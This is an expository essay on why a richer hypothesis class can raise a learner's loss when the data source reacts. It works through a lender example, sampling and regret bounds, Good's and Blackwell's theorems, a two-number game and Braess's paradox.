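# Richer and poorer hypothesis classes when the data source reacts to the learner

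## Learners, hypothesis classes and sources that react

A learning algorithm uses data to pick a prediction rule from a set of candidate rules, called its hypothesis class. With enough data, adding rules to the class is normally harmless, because the old rules remain available and a new one may fit better. This assumes that the learner's choices don't affect the data. But much data comes from people, firms and rival programs that adjust to the algorithm, and in these settings a learner with a larger class can end up with higher loss, even with unlimited data.

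### A lender and its two classes

A lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. For each past borrower, its records show whether the person had a steady income, whether they held many credit cards, and whether they repaid. The table gives invented figures for 100 typical applicants. We assume the same proportions hold for the whole population, so sample size does not matter.

| Income | Credit cards | Applicants | Of whom repay |
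|---|---|---|---|
| steady | many | 40 | 36 |
| steady | few | 20 | 8 |
| unsteady | many | 10 | 7 |
| unsteady | few | 30 | 6 |

A hypothesis is a rule that turns an application into a prediction, here "will repay" or "will default", and the lender approves applicants the rule predicts will repay. The hypothesis class is the set of rules from which the lender chooses. (The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the term "hypothesis set", and much of the work on strategic settings uses "model class".) Suppose the lender's first software reads only the income column. Its class then has four rules: lend to everyone, to no one, to people with steady incomes, or to people with unsteady ones. Software that reads both columns can make a separate prediction for each row of the table, which gives sixteen rules. These include the original four, since a rule can ignore the card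 column. The two classes are therefore nested, meaning the richer class contains every hypothesis in the poorer one and more.

To compare rules, the lender needs a loss, which is a number for how bad a single prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A rule's risk is its expected loss on a given distribution of applicants, and fitting means searching the class for the rule with the lowest risk. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* that nobody can compute the risk without knowing the distribution, so in practice the lender has to search for the rule with the lowest average loss on the records at hand. With the table for a population, the lender can compute the risk directly. The best rule in the poorer class lends to people with steady incomes. Sixteen of them default and 13 of the people it turns away would have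 repaid, so its risk is 0.29. The best rule in the richer class lends to anyone with many cards, whatever their income. Seven of its 50 borrowers default and 14 of the 50 others would have repaid, so its risk is 0.21.

So far the applicants are a passive source, meaning that their data do not depend on the learner's class, model or predictions. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf list a stronger condition among the theory's standard assumptions, that one unknown distribution generates all the examples and does not change over time. A recession that raised defaults would violate their assumption, but the source would still be passive because the recession would have come whichever rule the lender used. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) states the condition that matters here, describing ordinary supervised learning as assuming a distribution "unaffected by attempts to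 predict" the outcome.

Now suppose the applicants learn that the decision depends on how many cards they have. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes such a bank and notes that signing up for cards to raise a credit score takes little effort. Suppose also that having more cards doesn't improve a person's ability to repay. All fifty people with few cards get more of them, so the card rule approves all hundred applicants. Of these, 43 default, and the rule's risk rises from 0.21 to 0.43. The income rule's risk stays at 0.29, provided that a steady income is too hard to fake. Applicants who behave like this are a reactive source, meaning that their data change in response to the learner's class, model or predictions.

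There is field evidence that people do this. Digital lenders in developing countries score borrowers on how they use their phones, and *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that many borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. The researchers built a phone app to mimic these products and ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income, while others earned money for appearing intelligent. When the researchers disclosed the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard methods fell by 23% on average. No real loans were at stake, so the drop could be larger or smaller in actual lending. Participants found outgoing communications easier to manipulate than incoming ones, which supports the assumption that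 some features are harder to change than others.

### What a source may react to

In the example, the applicants reacted to the deployed model, the one rule in force. The usual formulation of this case comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). An applicant whose true file is x submits whichever file y maximises f(y) − c(x, y), where f(y) is +1 for approval and −1 for refusal, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Approval is worth 2 more than refusal, so an applicant whose true file would be refused changes it only if c(x, y) is less than 2 for some acceptable file y. This formulation assumes that she knows the rule. Secrecy gives the lender only limited protection, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) therefore studies applicants who have to estimate the rule from data.

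A more general description leaves out people's motives, so it applies whether they are gaming a model or are simply affected by its use. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) assign to every model θ the distribution D(θ) that results from deploying it, and they call the expected loss of θ on D(θ) its performative risk.

Some sources react to individual predictions, which does not require anyone to know the learner's rule. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) isolates this mechanism by making the probability of the outcome a function p*(x, ŷ) of the person's features x and the prediction ŷ that the person receives, while keeping the features fixed. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Some American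 school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then spend money on helping them. If the help works, the predictions become less accurate. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) compare the interest-rate effect with applicants' deliberate changes to their files. The lender could perhaps allow for the first by predicting default at each given rate. They regard the second as the harder problem because the changes destroy the correlations from which the lender learned.

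A source can also react to the hypothesis class that the learner is known to use. Suppose the lender announces that its next scoring software will read phone records. People can begin to change their phone habits before the lender has fitted a rule. They do not know the rule, but they know which rules are possible, and if they can work out how the lender will fit, they can predict the rule that any set of habits would produce. If the software read only income, they would have no reason to change their phone habits.

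Finally, an opponent may know the learning algorithm itself, the procedure that turns past data into the next rule. A fraud ring that knows the lender refits every month could repay small loans until the fitted rule favours profiles like theirs, then default on large ones. The ring exploits the order in which the data arrive, which doesn't matter to an applicant who faces one published rule. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) studies how such an opponent should play, and *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) studies the same problem when the opponent knows exactly which standard algorithm the learner runs. In this setting, the learner's loss has to be compared with the loss another fixed choice would have incurred on the data that choice would have produced. This comparison is called policy regret.

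### Who moves first

L(θ, e) is the lender's risk when it uses rule θ and the applicants behave in way e. Θ is the lender's hypothesis class. Four terms describe how the lender and the applicants may interact.

A best response is the action that is best for one party given what the other does. An applicant's best response is the file that brings her the most after accounting for the cost of changing it. The lender's best response is the rule in Θ with the lowest L(θ, e) on the applications as they stand.

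The lender's rule and the applicants' applications form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither side gains by changing alone.

The learner, here the lender, leads when it anticipates the applicants' best response b(θ) to each rule θ and commits to the rule in Θ that minimises L(θ, b(θ)).

When the learner follows, the applicants commit to their behaviour first, foreseeing which rule in Θ the lender will fit to it. The lender then fits that rule.

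Economists call a game with a leader and a follower a Stackelberg game. Hardt and colleagues make the learner the leader, as does most later work on strategic classification. Zrnic and colleagues argue that whether this is right for a particular lender depends less on who acted first than on who revises faster. Perhaps unexpectedly, the faster party is the follower. If the lender revises its rule once a year and applicants can change their files in a week, every rule soon applies to a population that has fully adapted to it, so the lender does best to anticipate that adaptation when choosing a rule. If the lender refits every night and applicants change their habits once a year, any new habit leads to a new rule almost at once, so the applicants should plan ahead.

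Their example of a reversed order comes from ride-sharing, where the drivers lead and the platform follows. Drivers have been observed to log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to register a shortage and raise fares, and then log back on. However, the argument requires a wide gap between the two speeds. When neither side can commit before the other, a Nash equilibrium is the more natural description.

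### The question

The earlier losses, 0.43 for the card rule and 0.29 for the income rule, are not yet a fair comparison of the two classes. A lender that sees 43 defaults will refit. Every applicant now holds many cards, so the card column carries no information, and the best-fitting rule in the richer class is the income rule, at 0.29. But a rule that ignores cards gives applicants no reason to open extra accounts. If the next applicants look like those in the table, the card rule will fit best again and the cycle can repeat, so a loss measured partway through is weak evidence about either class.

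The comparison therefore has to be between final outcomes. For a poorer class Θ, let V(Θ) be the learner's loss after the source has responded, at the outcome that corresponds to the given order of moves. For a richer class Θ′ that contains Θ, V(Θ′) is the loss when the process starts afresh with Θ′. Can V(Θ′) be greater than V(Θ)? Handina and Mazumdar (2024) pose essentially this question in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, for nested classes and a learner with full access to the data distribution.

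Each class is judged on the data that results from its use, so showing that some rule in Θ′ does well on the applications that Θ attracted doesn't show how well Θ′ would do. A lender with the richer class can still pick the income rule, but the question is whether it would keep to that rule when another fitted the current data better, and whether applicants would expect it to. In the example, a lender that leads can keep to it, and gets 0.29 from either class if extra cards are cheap enough for everyone, because using the card column gives no advantage once applicants respond. If a game has several equilibria, V is not a single number, and one has to say which equilibria are being compared. Handina and Mazumdar's main theorem assumes conditions that leave exactly one.

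Some other problems with larger classes fall outside the question. Overfitting, in which a rule fits the accidents of a small sample, disappears with enough data, and the question supposes unlimited data. Harm to third parties is also excluded. The fifty applicants who opened unwanted card accounts may have paid fees for them, but L counts only the learner's losses. Handina and Mazumdar similarly distinguish their question from earlier work on whether users fare worse when competing firms all adopt larger models. A learner's loss and other people's welfare can move in opposite directions, so evidence about one does not settle the other.

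Several disciplines bear on the problem. Statistical learning theory studies when a rule that fits past examples will also do well on new ones. Game theory studies what happens when each party's best action depends on what the others do. Economics studies how equilibria shift when an outside condition changes (comparative statics), and economists have long been concerned with statistical patterns that fail once policy relies on them. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, studies what it is reasonable to believe, which is harder to determine when holding or announcing a belief helps to make it true or false.

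## Why a larger class is normally safe

A one-line proof shows that V(Θ′) cannot be greater than V(Θ) when the source is passive and data is unlimited. Finite samples, predictions made one at a time, and the choice of whether to look at extra data need separate arguments, which come from statistics, forecasting and decision theory. Each of these arguments contains a step that can fail when the source reacts.

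### The best of a larger set

Suppose the applicants behave in way e whichever software the lender uses. Then

min L(θ, e) over θ in Θ′ ≤ min L(θ, e) over θ in Θ,

because the rule that attains the minimum on the right is also a candidate on the left. In the lender's table the two minima are 0.21 and 0.29. The richer class can make the best prediction in every row, so 0.21 is also the lowest risk that any rule could reach from these two columns. Statisticians call this the Bayes risk.

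Von Luxburg and Schölkopf split the difference between a fitted rule's risk and the Bayes risk into two parts. The approximation error is the gap between the Bayes risk and the risk of the best rule in the class, here 0.08 for the poorer class and zero for the richer. The estimation error is the gap between the risk of that best rule and the risk of the rule the learner picked from its sample. Adding rules to a class never raises the approximation error, so a larger class can increase the fitted rule's risk only by increasing the estimation error.

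The inequality has the same e on both sides. If the applicants change their behavior to e′ when they face the richer class, the lender has to compare the minimum of L(θ, e′) over Θ′ with the minimum of L(θ, e) over Θ. These are minima of different functions, so the fact that Θ′ contains Θ no longer guarantees that the first minimum is no higher than the second.

The argument does not strictly require a passive source. If applicants respond only to the rule in force and the lender foresees their response, each rule has the same loss L(θ, b(θ)) whichever class it came from, so minimising over more rules is still safe. This is why the lender that leads did no worse with the richer class, even though its applicants reacted.

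### The price in samples

In practice the lender sees a sample of n past borrowers, and the more rules it can choose from, the greater the chance that a bad one looks good by luck. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) bounds this cost for a finite class H in two steps. Hoeffding's inequality covers a single rule fixed in advance: the probability that its error rate on n independent records differs from its risk by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). But the lender picks its rule after seeing the records. The second step therefore adds up this probability over all |H| rules, so the chance that any of them is off by more than ε is at most 2|H|·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

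ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's error rate on the records lies within ε of its risk. When this holds, the fitted rule's risk exceeds the lowest in the class by at most 2ε, as Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. The fitted rule's risk is at most ε above its error rate on the records. That error rate is no higher than that of the best rule, the one with the lowest risk, because the lender chose the rule with the fewest errors on the records. The best rule's error rate is in turn at most ε above its own risk.

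ε depends on the size of the class only through a logarithm. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, going from 1,000 rules to 1,000,000 raises ε from about 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The lender's richer class has only sixteen rules, so about 2,020 records are enough to bring ε down to 0.04. With 95% probability, the rule fitted from that class then has a risk of at most 0.21 + 0.08 = 0.29. With at least that many records, the fitted rule almost certainly does at least as well as the best rule in the poorer class.

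Many classes are infinite. For example, "lend to anyone who earns more than t" is a different rule for every t. But many of these rules make identical predictions on a given sample, so the bound can use the number of distinct sets of predictions instead of the number of rules. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that it shatters. The lender's poorer class has VC dimension 2, because it can label "steady" and "unsteady" independently, and the richer class has VC dimension 4. Rules that draw a straight boundary through p numerical features have VC dimension p + 1.

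A class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most about (en/d)^d ways, where e is the base of natural logarithms. This grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ, the number of possible labelings, and the 1971 theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis depends on that difference. As *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) states it, the chance that any rule's average prediction on the sample is off by more than ε is at most 8(en/d)^d·exp(−nε²/32), which approaches zero as n grows. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting sample sizes. Coming within ε of the best rule in the class with probability at least 1 − δ takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² records, or (d + ln(1/δ))/ε if some rule in the class makes no errors. If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough for every distribution.

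An explicit version of the bound in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) adds √( (8/n)·[d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)] ) to the error rate on the records. For straight boundaries, a million records and δ = 0.05, this allowance is about 3.4 percentage points with ten features and 4.6 with twenty. With 10,000 records and ten features, it is 28 points, too large to be of much use to a lender. The bound has to hold for the worst possible distribution, and the paper describes it as intentionally conservative in small samples.

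Vapnik's structural risk minimisation lets a learner keep very rich classes available without always incurring their full allowance. The learner arranges its classes in a nested sequence and picks the rule that minimises the sum of its error rate on the records and the allowance for the smallest class that contains it. It picks a rule from a richer class only if the rule lowers the error rate by more than the extra allowance. Sterkenburg argues that this justifies a preference for simple rules without assuming that the truth is simple, because the preference is a means of getting a guarantee.

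The learner can also set the allowance rule by rule. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a bound in which each rule h has a prior weight P(h), the weights add up to 1, and the allowance for errors is √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ). Suppose a lender with 1,000 equally weighted rules adds a million more and gives the new rules 1% of the total weight. With 10,000 records, the allowance for each old rule starts at 2.2 percentage points and rises by about a thousandth of a point. Each new rule has an allowance of about 3.3 points, so the lender prefers a new rule to an old one only if it fits the records about one point better.

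All these bounds assume independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so more records only improve the estimate of the risk on that distribution. Even with millions of old records, the lender could not tell how the card rule would do once applicants had opened new accounts.

### Predictions made in sequence

Other guarantees don't assume a single distribution. Suppose the lender must state a probability of repayment for each applicant in turn, and learns the outcome before the next one arrives. Its log loss on an applicant is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A hypothesis h is now a way of producing such probabilities. If p_h is the product of the probabilities h gave to the actual outcomes, its total log loss is −ln p_h.

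A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight w_h and predicts with the weighted mixture, shifting weight after each outcome towards the hypotheses that predicted it best. The mixture's probability for the whole sequence is m = Σ w_h·p_h. As no term in this sum is negative, m is at least w_h·p_h for any single h, and taking logarithms gives

−ln m ≤ −ln p_h + ln(1/w_h).

The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most ln(1/w_h), where w_h is h's prior weight, however long the sequence is. If the lender adds new hypotheses and gives them 1% of the prior, every old weight is multiplied by 0.99. The guarantee against each old hypothesis then worsens by ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), over the entire sequence. The enlarged mixture's total loss also never exceeds the old mixture's by more than about 0.01 nats. If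 a million new hypotheses share the 1% equally, the enlarged mixture loses at most 18.4 nats more than the best of them. If that hypothesis loses 0.01 nats less per applicant than the old mixture, its advantage offsets the 18.4 nats within about 1,850 applicants.

A similar result covers losses other than log loss. It applies to prediction with expert advice, which *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (Freund, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) describes as a classic model of online learning. In each round, the learner spreads its weight over N experts, then sees every expert's loss and incurs the weighted average of those losses. An expert can be any prediction method, including a fixed rule from a hypothesis class. Exponential weighting gives each expert a weight proportional to exp(−η × its total loss so far), where η controls how fast the learner moves weight away from experts that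 do badly.

For losses between 0 and 1, the proof tracks W, the sum of these exponentials. W starts at N and can never fall below the best expert's own term, exp(−η × best total loss). In each round ln W falls by at least η times the learner's loss, less a correction of at most η²/8. Over T rounds the learner's total loss is therefore at most the best expert's plus (ln N)/η + ηT/8, and the best choice of η turns this excess into

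√( (T/2) ln N ).

The learner's excess loss, called external regret, is its loss minus that of the best fixed choice on the data that actually occurred. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound on this regret is about 107 with 10 experts and 186 with 1,000. Adding the 990 experts therefore raises the guaranteed limit on the learner's loss by at most about 79, less than one unit per hundred rounds. The limit falls if the best added expert's loss is more than that amount below the loss of the best original expert.

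Even a bound that grows with ln N overstates the regret when the experts are similar. Freund and colleagues bound the regret against the expert at a given rank, such as the one a tenth of the way down the ranking. Their bounds replace ln N with ln(1/ε), where ε is the fraction of experts that rank at least that high. If the best 100 of 1,000 experts do about equally well, the bound is roughly what it would be with ten experts. Rounds in which all experts have the same loss add nothing to the bound.

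Neither proof assumes anything about where the outcomes come from, and they may even depend on the learner's earlier predictions. However, using these bounds to compare classes requires a passive source. The bounds imply that a lender with 1,000 experts will do almost as well as it would have done with its original ten, but only if it would face the same sequence of outcomes in both cases.

### Free information

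The lender deciding whether to read the card column faces a similar choice to a person deciding whether to look at evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence cannot lower a person's expected utility if she will then update her probabilities correctly and choose the best act.

Let a₀ be the act she would choose without looking, and let s be what she might observe. If she looks, she chooses the act with the highest expected utility given s, so for every s she expects at least as much as a₀ would give her. Averaging over the possible values of s,

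E[ max E(u(a) | s) over a ] ≥ E[ E(u(a₀) | s) ] = E[u(a₀)].

The right-hand side is what she expects if she doesn't look. The inequality is strict when some observation with positive probability would make another act better than a₀. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) uses the same argument, with an arbitrary fixed action in place of a₀, to show that new information has non-negative value for a program that acts over time. The theorem is about expectations, so a particular observation can still mislead her.

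David Blackwell's theorem answers the more general question of when one source of information is better than another for everybody. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it by adding noise to the other without knowing the truth. For example, a card column in which a clerk has replaced a tenth of the entries at random is a garbling of the accurate column. Blackwell proved that the ungarbled signal is at least as good for every prior and every utility function, and that no other relation between two signals guarantees this. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives several equivalent conditions. One is that, for any finite set of actions, the better signal lets a person achieve every pattern of dependence between her action and the true state that the garbled one allows, and possibly more.

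A person who observes s can use any rule that maps s to an act, while a person who does not can use only the rules that ignore s. The second set is a subset of the first, just as a smaller hypothesis class is a subset of a larger one, so Good's theorem follows from the same inequality as before, with maximum expected utility in place of minimum risk. For the lender, using the card column lowers the error rate from 0.29 to 0.21, or eight fewer errors per hundred applicants. The analogy is imperfect because a class can also grow without any new information, as when the lender allows curved boundaries as well as straight ones.

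Blackwell's guarantee applies to people who use information well. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) studies the case where someone else applies a fixed and possibly bad rule to the results. It shows that better information can hurt if and only if the rule's expected loss, as a function of the probabilities it receives, fails to be concave, meaning that pooling two cases can give a lower loss than keeping them separate. Suppose a loan officer counts every error equally but approves only people whose chance of repaying is at least 80%. If all applicants have an 85% chance, he approves everyone and errs 15% of the time. If a report then splits them into equal groups with chances of 95% and 75%, he refuses the second group, three-quarters of whom would have repaid, and his error rate rises to 40%.

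Good's proof also gives a₀ the same expected utility whether or not she looks. This holds for a lone decision-maker whose evidence does not affect the world. In a game, other players may change what they do because they know she has looked, so the information can hurt her even if she uses it perfectly.

### Limits that remain with a passive source

The sampling bounds limit the harm a larger class can do but do not rule it out. In the classical picture, which Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe, a class that is too small underfits, one that is too large overfits, and a moderate size gives the lowest risk. Large neural networks often show a different pattern, called double descent. As the number of parameters grows, the error on new data falls, rises until the network can only just fit all its training examples, and then falls again. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*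 (2024) attributes this pattern to well-chosen inductive biases, meaning the training procedure's preference for some of the many networks that fit the data equally well.

Wilson reproduces double descent with a simple linear model and argues against judging a class by the number of rules it contains. In one experiment he fitted polynomials to data from three functions, using training sets of various sizes. He compared a second-order polynomial, a fifteenth-order one, and a fifteenth-order one with a penalty that grew with the order of each term. On average over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the others in every case. This supports using a large class with a preference for simple rules, although a preference that suits one problem may not suit another.

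A larger class may also be too large to search. Software that reads thirty yes/no columns can distinguish 2³⁰ kinds of applicant, about a billion, and a rule can assign either prediction to each kind. No computer could try all the resulting rules or store a weight for each one. Sterkenburg sets this problem aside, as most of the theory does, by assuming that the learner can find the rule with the lowest error on its records.

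Enlarging the class can do harm, even with plenty of data that doesn't react to the learner, when the learner computes its own training targets. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns the long-run value of each action from a fixed log of past decisions. Many methods repeatedly fit new estimates to targets computed partly from old estimates. These methods work well if the class is complete, meaning that the target computed from any estimate in the class is also in the class. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that adding functions can make a class less complete, because the targets computed from the new functions may lie outside it.

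Partial feedback is a more serious obstacle. The expert bound assumes that the learner sees what every expert would have lost, but a lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Theorists model this as a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees some features in each round, picks one of K actions and observes the loss of that action alone. For a single class Π of policies (rules that choose an action from the features), the Exp4 algorithm has regret of order √(KT ln|Π|), which again depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm.

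The difficulty comes when the learner has nested classes and doesn't know which one it needs. Ideally, its regret would match that of an algorithm designed for the small class if the best policy is there, and that of one designed for the large class otherwise. This is possible with full information, but *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* (Marinov and Zimmert, 2021) proves that it is generally impossible with partial feedback. If the learner keeps its regret against the small class to order C√T, then on some problems its regret against a larger class Π₂ is at least of order (ln|Π₂|/C)·√T. If ln|Π₂| = 100, then ignoring constants and the number of actions, an algorithm designed for Π₂ alone has regret 10√T. A learner that keeps its regret against the small class to √T can have regret 100√T against the large one. Reducing that to 10√T means allowing regret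 of 10√T against the small class as well.

Their proof for a source with fixed probabilities uses three actions. The small class contains one policy, which always takes a safe action with a known loss. Trying either of the other two actions reveals everything about that round, while the safe action reveals nothing. The large class adds k policies that choose between the two risky actions. Either all k are worse than the safe action, or exactly one is better. Marinov and Zimmert show that finding out whether a good policy exists takes about as many risky rounds as finding out which one it is. If there is none, the learner has paid for all of those rounds in vain. (This version covers algorithms that choose a policy before looking at the features. A further theorem, for all algorithms, rules out the general guarantee that researchers had hoped for.)

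The difficulty of choosing among classes depends on what the learner knows and which mistakes count against it. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (2019) gave a positive guarantee for losses that are linear in known features. *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) improved the rates for such classes by testing how much better the larger class's best policy is. Zhu (2023) shows in his dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning*, that the penalty for choosing among classes is a polynomial factor under partial feedback, compared with a logarithmic factor in supervised learning. He also finds that the penalty is modest when the learner only has to name the best action at the end and its mistakes along the way don't count against it.

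*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) studies actions whose rewards can change while the learner is not trying them. Even without noise, an action that once looked poor may have become the best, so a learner that cannot rule out change has to keep checking such actions. Zhang proves that a single policy must in some cases do worse than policies that know in advance how much the rewards can change, by a factor of order (T/A)^(1/4) for A actions and T rounds. The environment fixes all its changes before the first round, so it is still a passive source.

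### The shared premise

The arguments for enlargement all compare a learner that has the new hypotheses with one that lacks them, and they rely on the old hypotheses having the same losses in both cases. For example, if the income rule has a risk of 0.29 under the old software, it must have the same risk when the lender could use the card column but does not. A passive source guarantees this, but a reactive one may not, because applicants, rivals or borrowers can respond to the new options even if the learner does not use them.

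The Bayesian mixture bound and the expert bound still hold when the data source reacts to the learner, because they hold on any sequence, including one provoked by enlarging the class. But they then compare the learner's loss with the old hypotheses' losses on the provoked sequence. Suppose a lender has ten rules, the best of which is wrong about 29% of applicants. The lender adds 990 more, and applicants respond so that every rule is wrong at least 40% of the time. Over 10,000 applicants, exponential weighting would have kept the average loss with ten rules to about 0.30. With 1,000 rules the average loss is at least 0.40, yet the external regret is still within its bound, so external regret is a poor benchmark against opponents who react.

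## Why a larger class can lose at equilibrium

When a source reacts to the learner, enlarging the class gives the learner more rules to choose from and also changes the data it fits them to. The extra rules can only help, but the change in the data can hurt the learner by more than they help. When it does, the learner does better with a smaller class.

### Fit and reaction

Let L₁(e) be the lowest risk that any rule in the poorer class has on data e, and let L₂(e) be the lowest for the richer class. The poorer class provokes data e₁, and the richer class provokes e₂. In a Nash equilibrium, or when the learner follows, the learner ends with the rule in its class that best fits the data, so its final losses are L₁(e₁) and L₂(e₂). Their difference splits into two parts:

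L₂(e₂) − L₁(e₁) = [L₂(e₂) − L₁(e₂)] + [L₁(e₂) − L₁(e₁)].

The first bracket compares the two classes on the same data, so it is never positive, and its size is the gain in fit. The second is how much worse the poorer class would do on the data that the richer class induces than on the data it induces itself. Enlarging the class hurts only if the second bracket is larger than the gain in fit. For that to happen, the reaction must make the old rules perform worse, not just make the new ones useless.

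The applicants who open extra card accounts don't meet this condition. However many cards they hold, the income rule is wrong about 29% of applicants, so their reaction doesn't increase its risk. A lender whose final rule best fits its data therefore ends with a risk of at most 0.29 with either class.

Suppose instead that nobody opens extra accounts, but some reliable borrowers dislike having their card records read and go to another lender. If twenty people with steady incomes and many cards leave, all of whom would have repaid, the income rule still makes 29 errors, but among eighty applicants, so its risk rises from 0.29 to 0.36. The richer class makes 21 errors, a risk of 0.26, which is still below the 0.29 the lender would get with software that could not read the card column. If thirty such people leave, the richer class's risk is 21 in 70, or 0.30, and the lender would have done slightly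 better with that software.

### A game in two numbers

A small game shows how the loss changes as a class grows. The learner picks a number θ from the class [0, c], where a larger c means a richer class. The source picks a number e. Their losses are

learner: ½(θ − 1)² + ½e²

source: ½(e − θ/2)².

θ could be the weight a lender gives to phone records, and e the amount of false information in the applications. The lender's ideal weight is 1, and false information hurts the lender at any weight. Applicants falsify more when the weight is higher, and their best response is e = θ/2.

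The learner's best response doesn't depend on e. The learner picks θ = 1 if the class allows it, and otherwise the largest value available, c. The learner's loss at the Nash equilibrium is therefore ½(c − 1)² + c²/8 for c up to 1, and it stays at 1/8 for any larger c.

| Class | θ at equilibrium | e at equilibrium | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| only 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| [0, 0.4] | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
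| [0, 0.6] | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.125 |
| [0, 0.8] | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| [0, 2] | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Enlarging the class lowers the loss up to c = 0.8 and raises it from there to c = 1. Going from [0, 0.8] to [0, 1] lets the learner use its ideal weight, and the better fit lowers the loss by 0.02. But e rises from 0.4 to 0.5, which adds 0.045, so the loss goes up by 0.025 overall. Very small classes also do badly, since the loss is below its no-limit value of 0.125 only for limits between 0.6 and 1.

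### Restriction as commitment

A learner with the class [0, 1] could also choose θ = 0.8. If the source responded with e = 0.4, the learner would lose 0.10, as with the smaller class. But with e at 0.4, the learner can cut its loss to 0.08 by moving to θ = 1. The source then raises e to 0.5, which raises the learner's loss to 0.125. The learner would have lost less by staying at 0.8, but at every step its best response to the current data is to move away from 0.8.

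This problem disappears if the learner leads. The learner then minimises ½(θ − 1)² + θ²/8, which accounts for the source's response, and picks 0.8 from any class that contains it. So the richer class does worse in the Nash equilibrium because the learner can't commit to a rule it will later want to change. The smaller class helps by excluding the rules the learner would switch to.

The same reasoning applies to any game in which the source has a single best response b(θ) to each rule θ. Whatever class the learner restricts itself to, the source plays b(θ) against the learner's rule θ at equilibrium, so the learner's loss is L(θ, b(θ)). A learner that leads with the full class minimises this quantity over all rules, so no restriction can do better than leading. The learner can match the leader's loss by restricting its class to the single rule it would have chosen as leader.

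In economics, *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) studies this kind of move in two-stage games, where players first commit to subsets of their strategies and then play the game that remains. The paper characterises the payoffs that can result and shows that such commitments can lead to efficient outcomes even in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players who reason backwards from the last round would otherwise never cooperate. Both players can restrict themselves in Renou's games, whereas here only the learner does.

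A restriction works as a commitment only if the learner can't quietly drop it. A lender that refits its model every night can hardly promise to keep one rule, but it can buy software with no card column or operate under a law that forbids using one. The source doesn't need to know about the restriction if it adapts to whatever the learner deploys, in which case it will settle at 0.4 against a learner that cannot go above 0.8. A false belief that the learner never revises can also act as a commitment.

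### Older cases of harmful options

The best-known example of extra options doing harm comes from road traffic. Dietrich Braess published it in 1968, and Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated it into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. Drivers can go from a to z through either b or c. Each route has one link whose travel time is 10 times its traffic and another whose travel time is 50 plus its traffic. With six units of traffic, three take each route, and everyone's journey takes 30 + 53 = 83.

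Now the planners build a road from b to c, joining the two links that are fast when empty. The road takes 10 plus its traffic. The first driver to use it would need only 70, so others follow. At the new equilibrium two units take each of the three possible routes, and every journey takes 92. Whether the road does harm depends on the amount of traffic. With two units it cuts the journey from 61 to 52, and with twenty nobody uses it.

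In *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess calls the result counterintuitive but not a real paradox, since an equilibrium and an optimum are different things. The drivers would all gain by agreeing not to use the new road, but each would save time by breaking the agreement. The learner's problem is similar, except that a single learner can restrict itself without anyone else's agreement.

*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) studies a case closer to the learner's, in which only one party gets more options. Different groups of drivers know different sets of roads, and then one group learns of additional ones, perhaps from a navigation app. The paper proves that this group's journeys cannot get longer if the network is a chain of parts, in each of which every route has at least one road that no other route uses. For any other network, there are travel-time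 functions that make the group's journeys longer. Few real road networks are chains of this kind, so the paper concludes that the effect is hard to rule out in practice. That doesn't mean the effect is common, because even in other networks it occurs only with particular travel-time functions.

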